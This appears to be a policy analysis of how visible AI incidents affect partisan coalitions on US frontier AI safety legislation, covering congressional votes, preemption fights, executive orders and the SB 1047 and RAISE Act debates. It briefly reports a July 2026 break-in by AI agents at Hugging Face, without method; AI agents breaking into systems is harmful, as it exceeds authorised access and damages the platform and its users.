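# How visible AI incidents shift partisan coalitions on AI safety legislation

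## What would count as a shift, and how to detect one

Members of Congress and US state legislators now propose laws on artificial intelligence (AI) every year, and a small share of these address the safety of frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Over the same years, the general news has reported AI failures and harms, including sexual deepfakes, suicides linked to chatbots and, in July 2026, a break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A failure, a harm or a public warning about AI becomes a visible incident once the general news reports it and legislators cite it.

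Some supporters of regulation expect a bad enough AI incident to bring the two parties together, while others expect each party to see it as confirming what it already believed. The dispute is about coalitions, meaning the legislators, party factions, companies and groups that back or oppose the same bill. It is hard to settle from headlines because a burst of hearings, a bipartisan law on one narrow harm and a lasting change of sides can look similar in the first weeks.

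### How a bill becomes law, and where it can die

A federal bill must pass the House of Representatives (435 members) and the Senate (100 members) in identical wording, then go to the president. If it doesn't pass both chambers before the current two-year Congress ends, supporters must have it reintroduced in the next one.

Bills are most likely to fail early in the process. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) says that committees receive far more bills than they can examine. The chair, who always belongs to the majority party, picks the few that get a hearing or a markup, a meeting where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. In the House, the majority's leaders then decide which bills reach the floor. They bring up most bills under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of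 debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote.

A minority of senators can use the filibuster to block most bills unless 60 senators vote to end debate, a step called cloture. Budget measures and nominations need only a simple majority. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and will hold 56 Senate seats from January. An AI safety bill would therefore ordinarily need votes from at least four Republicans, and more if any Democrat defects. Democratic senators disagree about whether to change the filibuster rule.

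The president can also veto a bill. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which in a full Senate means 67 votes, or eleven Republicans plus the entire Democratic caucus. Overrides are rare, so Congress usually has to accommodate the president beforehand. A federal AI safety law in the next two years therefore needs votes from some Republican senators and, in practice, President Trump's consent.

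Most state legislatures have no equivalent of the U.S. Senate's 60-vote threshold, and in many states one party holds both chambers. A strict AI bill can therefore pass on one party's votes, so its passage in such a state is weak evidence about the other party. The bill's most serious opponent may be a governor of the majority party, who can veto it. State laws also shape the federal debate, because Congress can displace them (preemption) or set a federal floor, a minimum standard that leaves stricter state laws in force. Two legislators who agree entirely on testing AI models may still vote differently on a federal bill because they disagree about preemption.

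### Which bills count

AI safety legislation here means legislation that puts duties on the developers of frontier models. It may require them to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, report serious incidents, submit to outside audits, pay for certain harms, or maintain the ability to shut a model down. Some versions let a government agency order the shutdown.

Other AI bills attract different supporters and opponents. Child protection bills govern what chatbots and platforms may do with minors. Deepfake bills punish people who make or spread fake images, or require websites to remove them. Data center bills deal with land, water and electricity prices, and the people who argue about them often live near a building site. A senator can, without contradiction, support all three kinds of bill and oppose every duty on frontier developers.

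People who work in AI governance expect incidents to affect these subjects differently. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports on a Dublin panel that discussed cyberattacks, harm to children and failures of critical infrastructure as possible triggers for regulation. Gill Whitehead, a visiting policy fellow at Oxford, told the panel that society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children" and predicted that more incidents involving children would bring more regulation. Whitehead said infrastructure failure was probably the least emotive of the three. If that is right, a lopsided vote for a child safety bill is weak evidence of how the same legislators would vote on mandatory audits.

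### What political scientists expect after a disaster

A focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that puts a problem on the public's and lawmakers' agendas at the same time. In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied the political aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why some disasters change agendas and eventually policies. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a later encyclopedia article, describes the usual sequence. The event reveals a present or future harm, people and groups mobilize around the policy failure behind it, and an opening appears for intensive discussion and possibly a new law. Focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy areas, according to the article.

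Some AI incidents fit the definition better than others. A break-in by AI agents is sudden, but a laboratory's public warning has hurt nobody yet, and harm from chatbots tends to build up in private conversations. On the Dublin panel that Bracy covered, Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute said that with social media, action had to wait for whistleblowers and internal company studies, and that one-to-one conversations with a model are even harder to study. Lawmakers may therefore learn about some AI harms from evidence that emerges slowly, with no single event to date them from.

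The wider theory comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarizes it as three separate streams of activity: the problems that compete for attention, the solutions that people inside and outside government have worked out, and the politics of the day. Occasionally a policy window opens, a brief chance to join the three. Policy entrepreneurs, people who spend time and money promoting a change, join them by presenting their preferred solution as the answer to the problem of the moment. They can be lobbyists and advocates who work publicly, or academics and analysts whom few people notice, a distinction that Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) takes from later research.

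Disasters matter in this account because statistics and program reviews often fail to attract attention on their own. *During Disaster* (2021) quotes Kingdon's line that problems "need a little push". But advocates already have their solutions when the policy window opens. The Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, describes the window as a chance for them to promote "their pet solutions". An incident that helps the sponsor of a testing mandate can equally help a colleague who wants preemption or more money for cyberdefense.

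So the theory predicts more about which issues get attention than about who takes which side. Kingdon built it to explain how issues get onto the agenda, and the extensions to final decisions came later, as DeLeo and colleagues note. Research on parties is more useful for understanding who ends up voting with whom.

*How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan Motivated Reasoning* (Bisgaard, 2019) reports four randomized experiments in the United States and Denmark that gave participants good or bad news about economic growth. Supporters of rival parties revised their view of the economy in the same way, but they credited their own party for good news and blamed others for bad news. Supplying credible arguments about whether the government was responsible did little to change this, because people judged the same argument strong or weak depending on whether the news was good or bad. Participants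 also came up with convenient explanations by themselves when asked open questions that did not mention the government.

This suggests that everyone may accept that an AI incident happened and was serious, but still disagree about what caused it. One party might blame the absence of rules, while the other blames one careless company or the rules already in place. It is uncertain whether the pattern applies to AI, though. Voters can easily blame the governing party for a weak economy, but an AI failure is primarily a company's responsibility, and voters may not know which side to take until their leaders tell them.

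Party leaders can also close a partisan divide. Bisgaard and Slothuus (2018), in *Partisan Elites as Culprits?*, surveyed the same Danish voters five times around the time the center-right government abruptly began describing the budget deficit in more negative terms, and also ran two survey experiments. The government's supporters adopted the new message, while opposition voters rejected it. The change of message could narrow the gap between the two groups, and even eliminate it. One Danish dispute about a deficit is weak evidence for predictions about American AI policy, but it does suggest checking what party leaders say after an incident before reading much into a poll.

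### Realignment, absorption and agenda effect

These theories lead to competing predictions about the months after an incident.

Realignment is a lasting change in which side parties or factions take. If it occurred, members of a party that used to oppose duties on frontier developers would start voting for them, on more than one bill, and would keep doing so after news coverage fades. Absorption occurs when each party reads the incident as confirming its earlier position. Both sides would then cite the same event for opposite purposes, and the votes would stay where they were. An agenda effect is an increase in bills, hearings and attention without any change of sides. It often accompanies absorption, but legislators' speeches can distinguish the two, because an agenda effect requires only that legislators talk about the incident more, while absorption requires that they draw opposite lessons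 from it.

A cross-party coalition on one narrow harm falls somewhere between these and realignment. Members of both parties might agree on removing fake sexual images, for example, while still disagreeing about audits. Such a coalition can pass a law, and people easily mistake it for the start of a broader shift.

Realignments tend to be slow. *How Does Party Position Change Happen?* (Karol, 2023) traces support for gay rights in Congress from 1975 to 2022 by counting how many members of each party formally signed on to bills as cosponsors. In the first four years, fewer than a tenth of House Democrats cosponsored the main anti-discrimination bill. All Democrats in Congress now support gay rights, while Republicans have changed far less. Karol attributes the divergence chiefly to organized groups, with gay rights activists becoming part of the Democratic coalition and the religious right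 becoming part of the Republican one.

Parties may also change position by a faster route. In an earlier book on party position change, Karol distinguished parties that respond to new demands from groups they already contain, parties that take in new groups, and parties that experiment on "groupless" issues, where no organized bloc constrains them. Frontier AI safety fit the last category better a few years ago than it does now that companies lobby on it. Either way, July to December 2026 is too short a period to establish a realignment, though one could begin then.

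### Measuring the gap

A simple number helps to keep these outcomes apart. For any recorded vote, let *D* be the share of voting Democrats in favor and *R* the share of voting Republicans in favor. The party gap is

G = |*D* − *R*|

in percentage points, so that 0 means the parties voted alike and 100 means they split completely. The change after an incident is ΔG = G(after) − G(before), and it means something only if the two votes are on the same measure or on very similar ones. Polls allow the same calculation with voters in place of legislators. The emphasis on relative position follows *Explaining Party Position Change* (2009), the opening chapter of Karol's book, which studies where the parties stand in relation to each other.

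Suppose a House of 200 Democrats and 220 Republicans (the figures are invented) votes on a testing mandate for frontier models, then votes on the same mandate again after a frightening incident.

| | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety bills introduced | 4 | 12 |
| Democrats for the mandate | 180 of 200 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Republicans for the mandate | 44 of 220 (20%) | 44 of 220 (20%) |
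| Party gap G | 70 points | 70 points |
| Republican signatures on all the bills | 20 | 60 |
| Individual Republicans who signed | 5 | 5 |

Bills and Republican signatures have both tripled, but ΔG is zero. The signatures tripled only because the same five Republicans signed twelve bills instead of four. This is a pure agenda effect, though a press release could truthfully call it a surge of bipartisan activity. If 165 Republicans (75 percent) had joined 180 Democrats on a separate bill against one narrow harm, G on that bill would have been 15 points, while G on the mandate would have stayed at 70. A realignment would require the gap on the mandate itself to fall and stay down through later votes.

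G misses some shifts. If support rises by 20 points in both parties, G does not change, although the bill may now pass. If support goes from 70 percent in one party and 30 in the other to 30 and 70, G is 40 both times, even though the parties have switched sides. G should therefore always be reported with each party's share in favor. A bill can also pass despite a wide gap. The same-sex marriage bill of December 2022 became law even though, by Karol's count, Republicans voted against it 169 to 39 in the House and 36 to 12 in the Senate. Democrats were united in favor, so the gaps were about 81 and 75 points.

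Roll-call votes on AI safety are scarce, so detecting a shift depends largely on other evidence. Cosponsor lists are the best substitute, since members can sign a bill that leaders never bring to a vote. The useful figure is how many individual members of the other party sign on for the first time. Named legislators who reversed their position on comparable text are even stronger evidence. The text must be comparable because if sponsors drop audits to win over a skeptic, for example, the skeptic may support the new version without having changed position. Likewise, a company's endorsement is the strongest evidence when it backs provisions the company used to oppose, and much weaker evidence when it backs a new and weaker bill.

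### How the evidence can mislead

Near-unanimous votes are the easiest to misread. House leaders reserve suspension of the rules for bills that can win two-thirds, and committees seldom hold a markup unless they expect a majority, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Leaders have therefore already kept many disputes out of the recorded votes. A 400–10 vote gives a G close to zero, but that may only mean the sponsors removed every clause the parties disagree on. The Senate can also pass a bill by unanimous consent, which records no individual votes. Votes on amendments, where they exist, show more about where the parties disagree.

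A bill's timing can also be misleading. Based on Kingdon's theory, we should expect many bills credited to an incident to predate it. A sponsor whose bill has sat in committee for a year will naturally present it as a response to last week's news. The introduction date and earlier drafts show whether the incident changed the bill or only the sponsor's argument for it.

A party's legislators may vote against what most of its voters support. Karol cites surveys in which 55 percent of Republican identifiers supported same-sex marriage when most Republicans in Congress voted against it. Karol's explanation is that politicians give extra weight to activists who care intensely and help in campaigns. A poll showing that Republican voters favor AI testing is therefore some evidence of a political opportunity, but poor evidence of how Republican legislators will vote.

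Job losses, electricity bills, rivalry with China or a quarrel between the president and one company could also push a legislator toward regulation in the same month as an AI failure. Bracy quotes Simon MacDougall, who opened the Dublin discussion, as saying that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation"; timing, public pressure and the way shocks combine matter too. Legislators' stated reasons help somewhat in identifying the cause, though legislators have an incentive to name the most sympathetic one. Comparing support for different measures helps more. If support for data center limits rose just as fast as support for frontier testing, the incident is a doubtful explanation for either.

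Elections are the hardest complication in late 2026, because they change which legislators vote without changing any legislator's mind. Political scientists have long argued over whether the conversion of sitting members or their replacement matters more. The older view held that members rarely switch because they fear looking unprincipled, but Karol finds that many do adapt. Suppose that 20 of the 44 Republicans in the invented House who favored the mandate lose their seats to Democrats who also favor it. Republican support falls to 24 of 200, or 12 percent, and Democratic support becomes 200 of 220, about 91 percent. G rises from 70 to 79 points, even though the mandate still has 224 supporters and no legislator has changed position.

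## Where the parties in Congress stood before the summer of 2026

In 2024 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House appointed a task force on AI with twelve members from each party. At the end of that year it published a 253-page report with 85 recommendations, which all 24 members endorsed. Rep. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, recalled "a real bipartisan push to do something" in an interview with NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. By June 2026, when NOTUS published a survey of congressional views on AI, those views largely followed party lines. Most of the division therefore came before the incidents of that summer, which makes June 2026 a better baseline than 2024 for judging what those incidents changed.

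### How far apart the parties were

Anusha Mathur of NOTUS collected public statements and AI-related bills from as many members of Congress as possible and sorted 256 of the 535 into three groups. (The article's party counts add up to 255: 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents.) Mathur usually labeled members "critical" if they had sponsored safeguards or spoken skeptically about AI, and "positive" if they had argued for deregulation to advance it. The rest were "mixed". Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether the label fit. Ten gave interviews, 38 sent statements, and Mathur changed some labels in response.

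Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive and under 15 percent were critical. Among the Democrats, nearly 60 percent were critical and under 15 percent were positive. The gap between the parties in the share of critical members was around 45 points, which is wide but well short of a complete split.

Mathur describes the method as inherently subjective. It also leaves out more than half of Congress, probably the members who talk about AI least. A bigger problem for this report is that the labels cover AI in general rather than safety legislation in particular. Mathur's example of a positive Republican is Sen. Mike Lee of Utah, who had written in favor of easier permits for AI infrastructure. A senator could hold that view and still want mandatory tests for frontier models.

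The first version of the database had a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, about 9 percent of all the Democrats classified. After Mathur's email, their press staff objected that the label was too simple. Rep. Dave Min of California, for example, had warned at a roundtable that AI could lead to "a revolution on our hands", but then sent a statement that praised AI's innovation while also mentioning its risks. Mathur moved Min and the others to "mixed". Only one Republican office asked for a change, to have its member listed as very positive. Republicans apparently had more settled views in June 2026, while a fair number of Democrats wanted to avoid committing to a position. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that the AI industry's election spending affects members of Congress, and some Democrats also worry about falling behind China.

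The parties could still agree on legislation against narrow harms. The House passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, by 409 to 2. The act is the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of federal AI bills, updated in mid-June.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

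The clearest votes were on preemption. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws into President Trump's budget bill. Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, so the moratorium could in principle become law without any Democratic votes.

Rep. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, proposed an amendment to remove the AI moratorium. Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025) quotes him calling it an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech". The amendment failed by 24 votes to 29, according to the committee's official record, *Full Committee Markup* (2025), and the committee then approved the section containing the moratorium by 29 to 24. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, reports that the Democrats were united, so the gap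 between the parties was 100 percentage points. The full House later passed the budget bill by 215 to 214, with one member voting present, as MeriTalk's *AI Regulation Debate Heats Up as House OKs State Preemption Bill* reports. That vote is poor evidence of members' positions on AI because they were also voting on taxes and spending.

Seven weeks after the committee vote, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus and 52 of the 53 Republicans voted to strike it, which reduced the party gap from 100 points to about 2. Such a rapid change of opinion would be very unusual, and events in the days before the vote suggest a different explanation.

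Sen. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, had rewritten the moratorium so that states that regulated AI would lose federal subsidies for broadband internet or AI infrastructure. A majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, signed a letter against it (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Sen. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, counted 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation among the opponents (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*).

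Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted child safety laws and a Tennessee law that stops AI companies from copying musicians' voices. By Cruz's account, Trump called it "a terrific agreement". Blackburn abandoned it on Monday night, citing problems with the language, and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. Cruz suggested adopting the amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a roll call, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). It took place after 4 a.m. Cruz voted to strike the provision, and only Sen. Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

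Some of the 99 senators who voted to strip the moratorium were conceding defeat. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" had Blackburn stayed with it. He had an interest in saying this, but Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who opposed the moratorium, also said that it had looked hours earlier as if it might survive. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) attributes the result to opposition from a handful of Republicans, who cited deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments. None of those objections depends on a view about frontier models. The vote also left existing state laws in place and imposed no duty on any developer.

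Harm to children was already part of the argument over the moratorium. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing a chatbot company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, wrote that the moratorium would let companies market dangerous products with no accountability. Blackburn also praised the states for protecting children online in remarks on the Senate floor. The effect of such cases is hard to separate from that of the governors or the country music industry, but the cases gave Republicans a reason to defend state laws even if they did not support regulation in general.

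### Trump's order and the White House framework

Supporters of preemption tried a second time later in 2025 but could not get it into the annual defense bill. On December 11, Trump then issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It gave the Attorney General 30 days to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws and required the department to deny states with such laws part of their remaining broadband money. This funding condition was close to the one the Senate had struck out five months earlier.

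An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump also told White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. He told them not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, most data center matters or the states' own use of AI. The order allowed for more exemptions but did not include one for laws on frontier model safety.

The White House published the resulting framework on March 20, 2026. It is a non-binding list of recommendations, as *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains. The White House wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, penalizing developers for what other people do with their models, or unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. The White House also opposed a new federal AI regulator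 and "open-ended liability" for AI companies, according to Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, it offered protections for children, household electricity bills and people whose likeness appears in deepfakes.

On frontier models, the White House plan asked only that national security agencies have the capacity to understand the potential risks. It did not mention out-of-control AI agents, as Kim and O'Brien (2026) note in *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*. The plan would thus have taken power over frontier developers away from the states without creating federal duties for those developers.

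House Republican leaders and the chairs of three committees endorsed the framework the same day. Democrats were mostly dismissive. Rep. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey said it lacked strong accountability for AI companies. According to *Tech* (2026), an analysis on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, Democrats also complained that it lacked protections for labor and privacy, transparency, ways for consumers to seek redress and a serious role for states. House Democrats also introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to preserve state AI laws, as Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports.

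However, their refusal to bargain is imperfect evidence of how much they disagreed. Lieu, a California Democrat in the House leadership, thought the party should wait until after the midterm elections, when he expected it to have more leverage. A Democrat who found the framework tolerable would have had the same reason to wait.

### Factions inside each party

Cruz and the House Republican leaders want few federal rules and broad preemption of state laws. In late 2025 Cruz introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal regulations for up to ten years. Steptoe's tracker also lists a bill by Sen. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming that would shield some developers from lawsuits. But these Republicans accept rules on particular harms. Cruz sponsored the Senate version of the Take It Down Act and a bill requiring family accounts for children who use chatbots.

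Sen. Josh Hawley of Missouri goes much further. Hawley and Sen. Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would make developers liable for harm their systems cause. Hawley also worked with Sen. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, on a bill to require age checks for chatbots. Because Hawley already backed a legal duty on AI developers, his support for another one after July 2026 would not by itself mean he had changed sides.

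Blackburn is harder to place. Two days before the White House published its framework, the senator released a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI developers, a legal obligation to design their products to prevent harm to users. It would also end Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The draft would preempt state laws, but only those that conflict with its own protections. In 2025, Blackburn seems to have objected less to a national standard than to a ban on state laws that put nothing in their place.

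The two Republican factions can draw different lessons from the same event, so the pattern of absorption also appears within one party. In March 2026 a Los Angeles court found Meta and YouTube liable for making their products addictive. Hawley called the verdict "hugely significant" and urged Congress to ban AI chatbots for minors, while Rep. Kat Cammack of Florida said it was not the "bombshell that everyone thinks". Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* reports both reactions.

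Among Democrats, Rep. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts represents those seeking a compromise. In early June 2026, Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft that combined some national safety guidelines with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development. A House Democratic commission on AI, led by Lieu, Gottheimer and Rep. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, rejected it the same day. The AFL-CIO labor federation, the American Civil Liberties Union and the AI safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation all opposed its preemption clause. Republican leaders were also unenthusiastic, and Majority Leader Steve Scalise said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation instead. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) covers these reactions. Lieu agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent and promised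 a Democratic framework by the end of the year, so their disagreement was largely about how much to concede on state laws.

Sen. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who votes with the Democrats, leads a wing that wants to change who controls the AI industry. Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers, which Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called "idiocy". In June Sanders also announced a bill to give the federal government a 50 percent stake in the major AI companies. Days later Trump told reporters that the public might become "a partner" in AI firms through government stakes. Sanders and Trump partly agreed on ownership, but not on testing models or on audits.

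### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Trump also moved somewhat toward oversight of frontier models before the summer. On June 2 he ordered federal agencies to design, by August 1, a voluntary framework through which developers could work with the government before releasing a frontier model. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) lists this framework alongside a clearinghouse for cybersecurity information and an instruction to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would administer classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

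The hacking abilities of new models appear to have prompted the order. DLA Piper's *"Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" Executive Order* (2026) quotes the order's statement that advanced models' capabilities "introduce new national security considerations". A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) describes months of reported debate inside the administration about how much such models could accelerate cyberattacks. The order came before the July break-in at Hugging Face, so that incident cannot have prompted it.

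Industry objections then narrowed the text. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The review period shrank from 90 days to 30, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*.

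Observers disagreed about how much had changed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) saw a "marked change" from Trump's earlier approach, while Insurance Journal (2026) headlined its article *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order*. Both descriptions are defensible. The administration had not previously been involved in evaluating models before release, but the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or approval. A security threat had persuaded a Republican president that the government should look at new models early, but not that it should require anything of their developers.

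### Does holding power explain the split?

The parties' positions may depend mostly on which one is in power and little on ideology. Voters hold governing parties responsible for economic growth, so those parties may promote AI, while opposition parties are free to stress its dangers and call for rules. If so, elections would change the parties' positions more than incidents would.

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, provide a partial test. They collected about 1.5 million speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in the national parliaments of 33 countries, including the United States. A language model picked out 5,317 speeches that connected AI to work and coded whether the speaker presented AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response the speaker favored. In 97.8 percent of 538 test cases, the model agreed with a human coder on whether a speech was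 relevant. Chueri and Törnberg then compared governing and opposition parties, controlling for country, year and the party's ideological family.

Governing parties were somewhat more likely to call AI an opportunity and favor investment, while opposition parties leaned toward calling it a threat and favoring regulation. Differences by ideology were much larger. In speeches with a clear diagnosis, radical-left parties described AI as a threat to work roughly nine times in ten. Center-right and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity in about 80 to 86 percent of theirs, and social democrats used the two descriptions about equally. The study concerns jobs rather than frontier safety, and it shows only correlation, so it cannot establish what a party does when it enters office.

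The American record also does not fit the simple version well. President Biden, a Democrat, issued an order on safe and trustworthy AI in 2023 that included new safety and security standards. Democrats continued to favor AI rules after they lost the presidency.

A narrower and more plausible version is that Republicans in Congress follow a president of their own party. Rep. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that Trump's early hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress", and Rep. Vince Fong, a California Republican, called the president's leadership on AI "critical". Republicans following Trump would fit what Bisgaard and Slothuus found among government supporters in Denmark. It would also make the June order more important, even though its terms are voluntary, because Trump could give Republican members permission to go further.

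### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Surveys of local officials before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 provide one early test of whether a sudden change in AI's visibility can narrow the party gap. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, and Republicans accounted for most of the increase.

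| Agree that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic officials | 75% | 84% | +9 |
| Republican officials | 43% | 68% | +25 |
| Party gap | 32 points | 16 points | −16 |

The gap halved, and being out of power cannot explain the Republican increase, because Biden was president during both surveys. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35 to 55 percent. Over the same period, AI clearly moved up the agenda in Congress, where the number of AI-related bills rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023.

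This is evidence that Republican officeholders can move quickly on AI. But ChatGPT was a popular product, not a failure or a disaster, and Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other influences during that year. Democrats started at 75 percent, so they had less room to rise. Officials can also agree that the government should regulate AI without committing to any particular rule, and most of these officials thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

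Democrats remained more supportive of specific policies, including rules to ensure that AI systems are safe and fair, even though officials of both parties expected similar harms. This resembles Bisgaard's findings on economic news. The second survey also took place only about half a year after ChatGPT's release, too early to learn whether Republican officials would keep their new view once Trump and the party's leaders in Congress had come out against most AI regulation.

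## State fights over frontier AI laws, from SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

While Congress argued over whether to block state AI laws, legislators in California and New York passed three bills aimed at frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a milder successor, SB 53, a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. No AI disaster preceded any of these bills, so they provide a baseline for judging the effect of incidents. If the parties already united or divided over a bill based on forecasts, the same pattern after an incident is weak evidence that the incident caused it.

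### What the sponsors cited

Sen. Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis of SB 1047, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), opens with a statement by current and former employees of frontier AI companies warning of entrenched inequality, misinformation and a loss of control over autonomous systems "potentially resulting in human extinction". The committee's analysis of SB 53 a year later, *CalCompute* (2025), also describes possibilities, such as a model that could cure a disease or design the next pandemic.

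The New York sponsors came closer to citing incidents. Sen. Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, relied mainly on forecasts in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025). The forecasts included an international expert panel's warning about AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and OpenAI's finding that its latest model was "on the cusp" of helping novices reproduce a known biological threat. But he also listed real misuse of American models by a cybercrime network, for surveillance in China, and for scams run from Cambodia.

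Those cases were far smaller than the harms the bill was meant to prevent. The RAISE Act defines critical harm as injury to at least 100 people or about $1 billion in damage, according to the bill tracker PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. Gounardes used the misuse cases to argue more generally for safeguards, comparing AI without them to a car without seatbelts. Assembly sponsor Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, appealed to public opinion instead. MLex's *New York lawmakers announce passage of frontier AI safety bill* (2025) quotes him as saying Americans had been "screaming for" basic guardrails.

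### SB 1047 divided Democrats and AI companies

Under SB 1047, developers would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a large model down completely before they began training it. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general, who could have sued them. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces the legislature's summary of these duties. Fortune (2024) describes the standard as "reasonable care" to avoid severe harm, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in property damage.

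The Senate first passed the bill in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. Lobbying then intensified, and while the bill was in the Assembly, Wiener accepted amendments that mostly favored the companies. Among other changes, he dropped a proposed state office that would have reviewed developers' safety certifications, and developers no longer had to make those certifications under penalty of perjury. The bill became stricter on audits, however, moving their start date from 2028 to 2026.

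Support did not grow after the amendments. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amendments by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). In May, only one senator had voted against the bill, which was then stricter on balance. Seven others had not voted, so some of the nine opponents may have disliked the bill all along.

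The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists how each member voted but not their parties. Matching the names to parties gives 46 Democrats in favor and 7 against, and 2 Republicans in favor and 9 against. Support was therefore about 87 percent among voting Democrats and 18 percent among voting Republicans, for a party gap of 69 points. (Early news reports gave the result as 41 to 9. Members of the Assembly may add their votes after the presiding officer announces a result.)

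That gap understates the Democratic opposition. A California bill needs a majority of all 80 Assembly seats, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. At least seven Democrats who voted on other bills that day did not vote on SB 1047, nor did six Republicans. The bill still received seven more votes than the 41 it needed.

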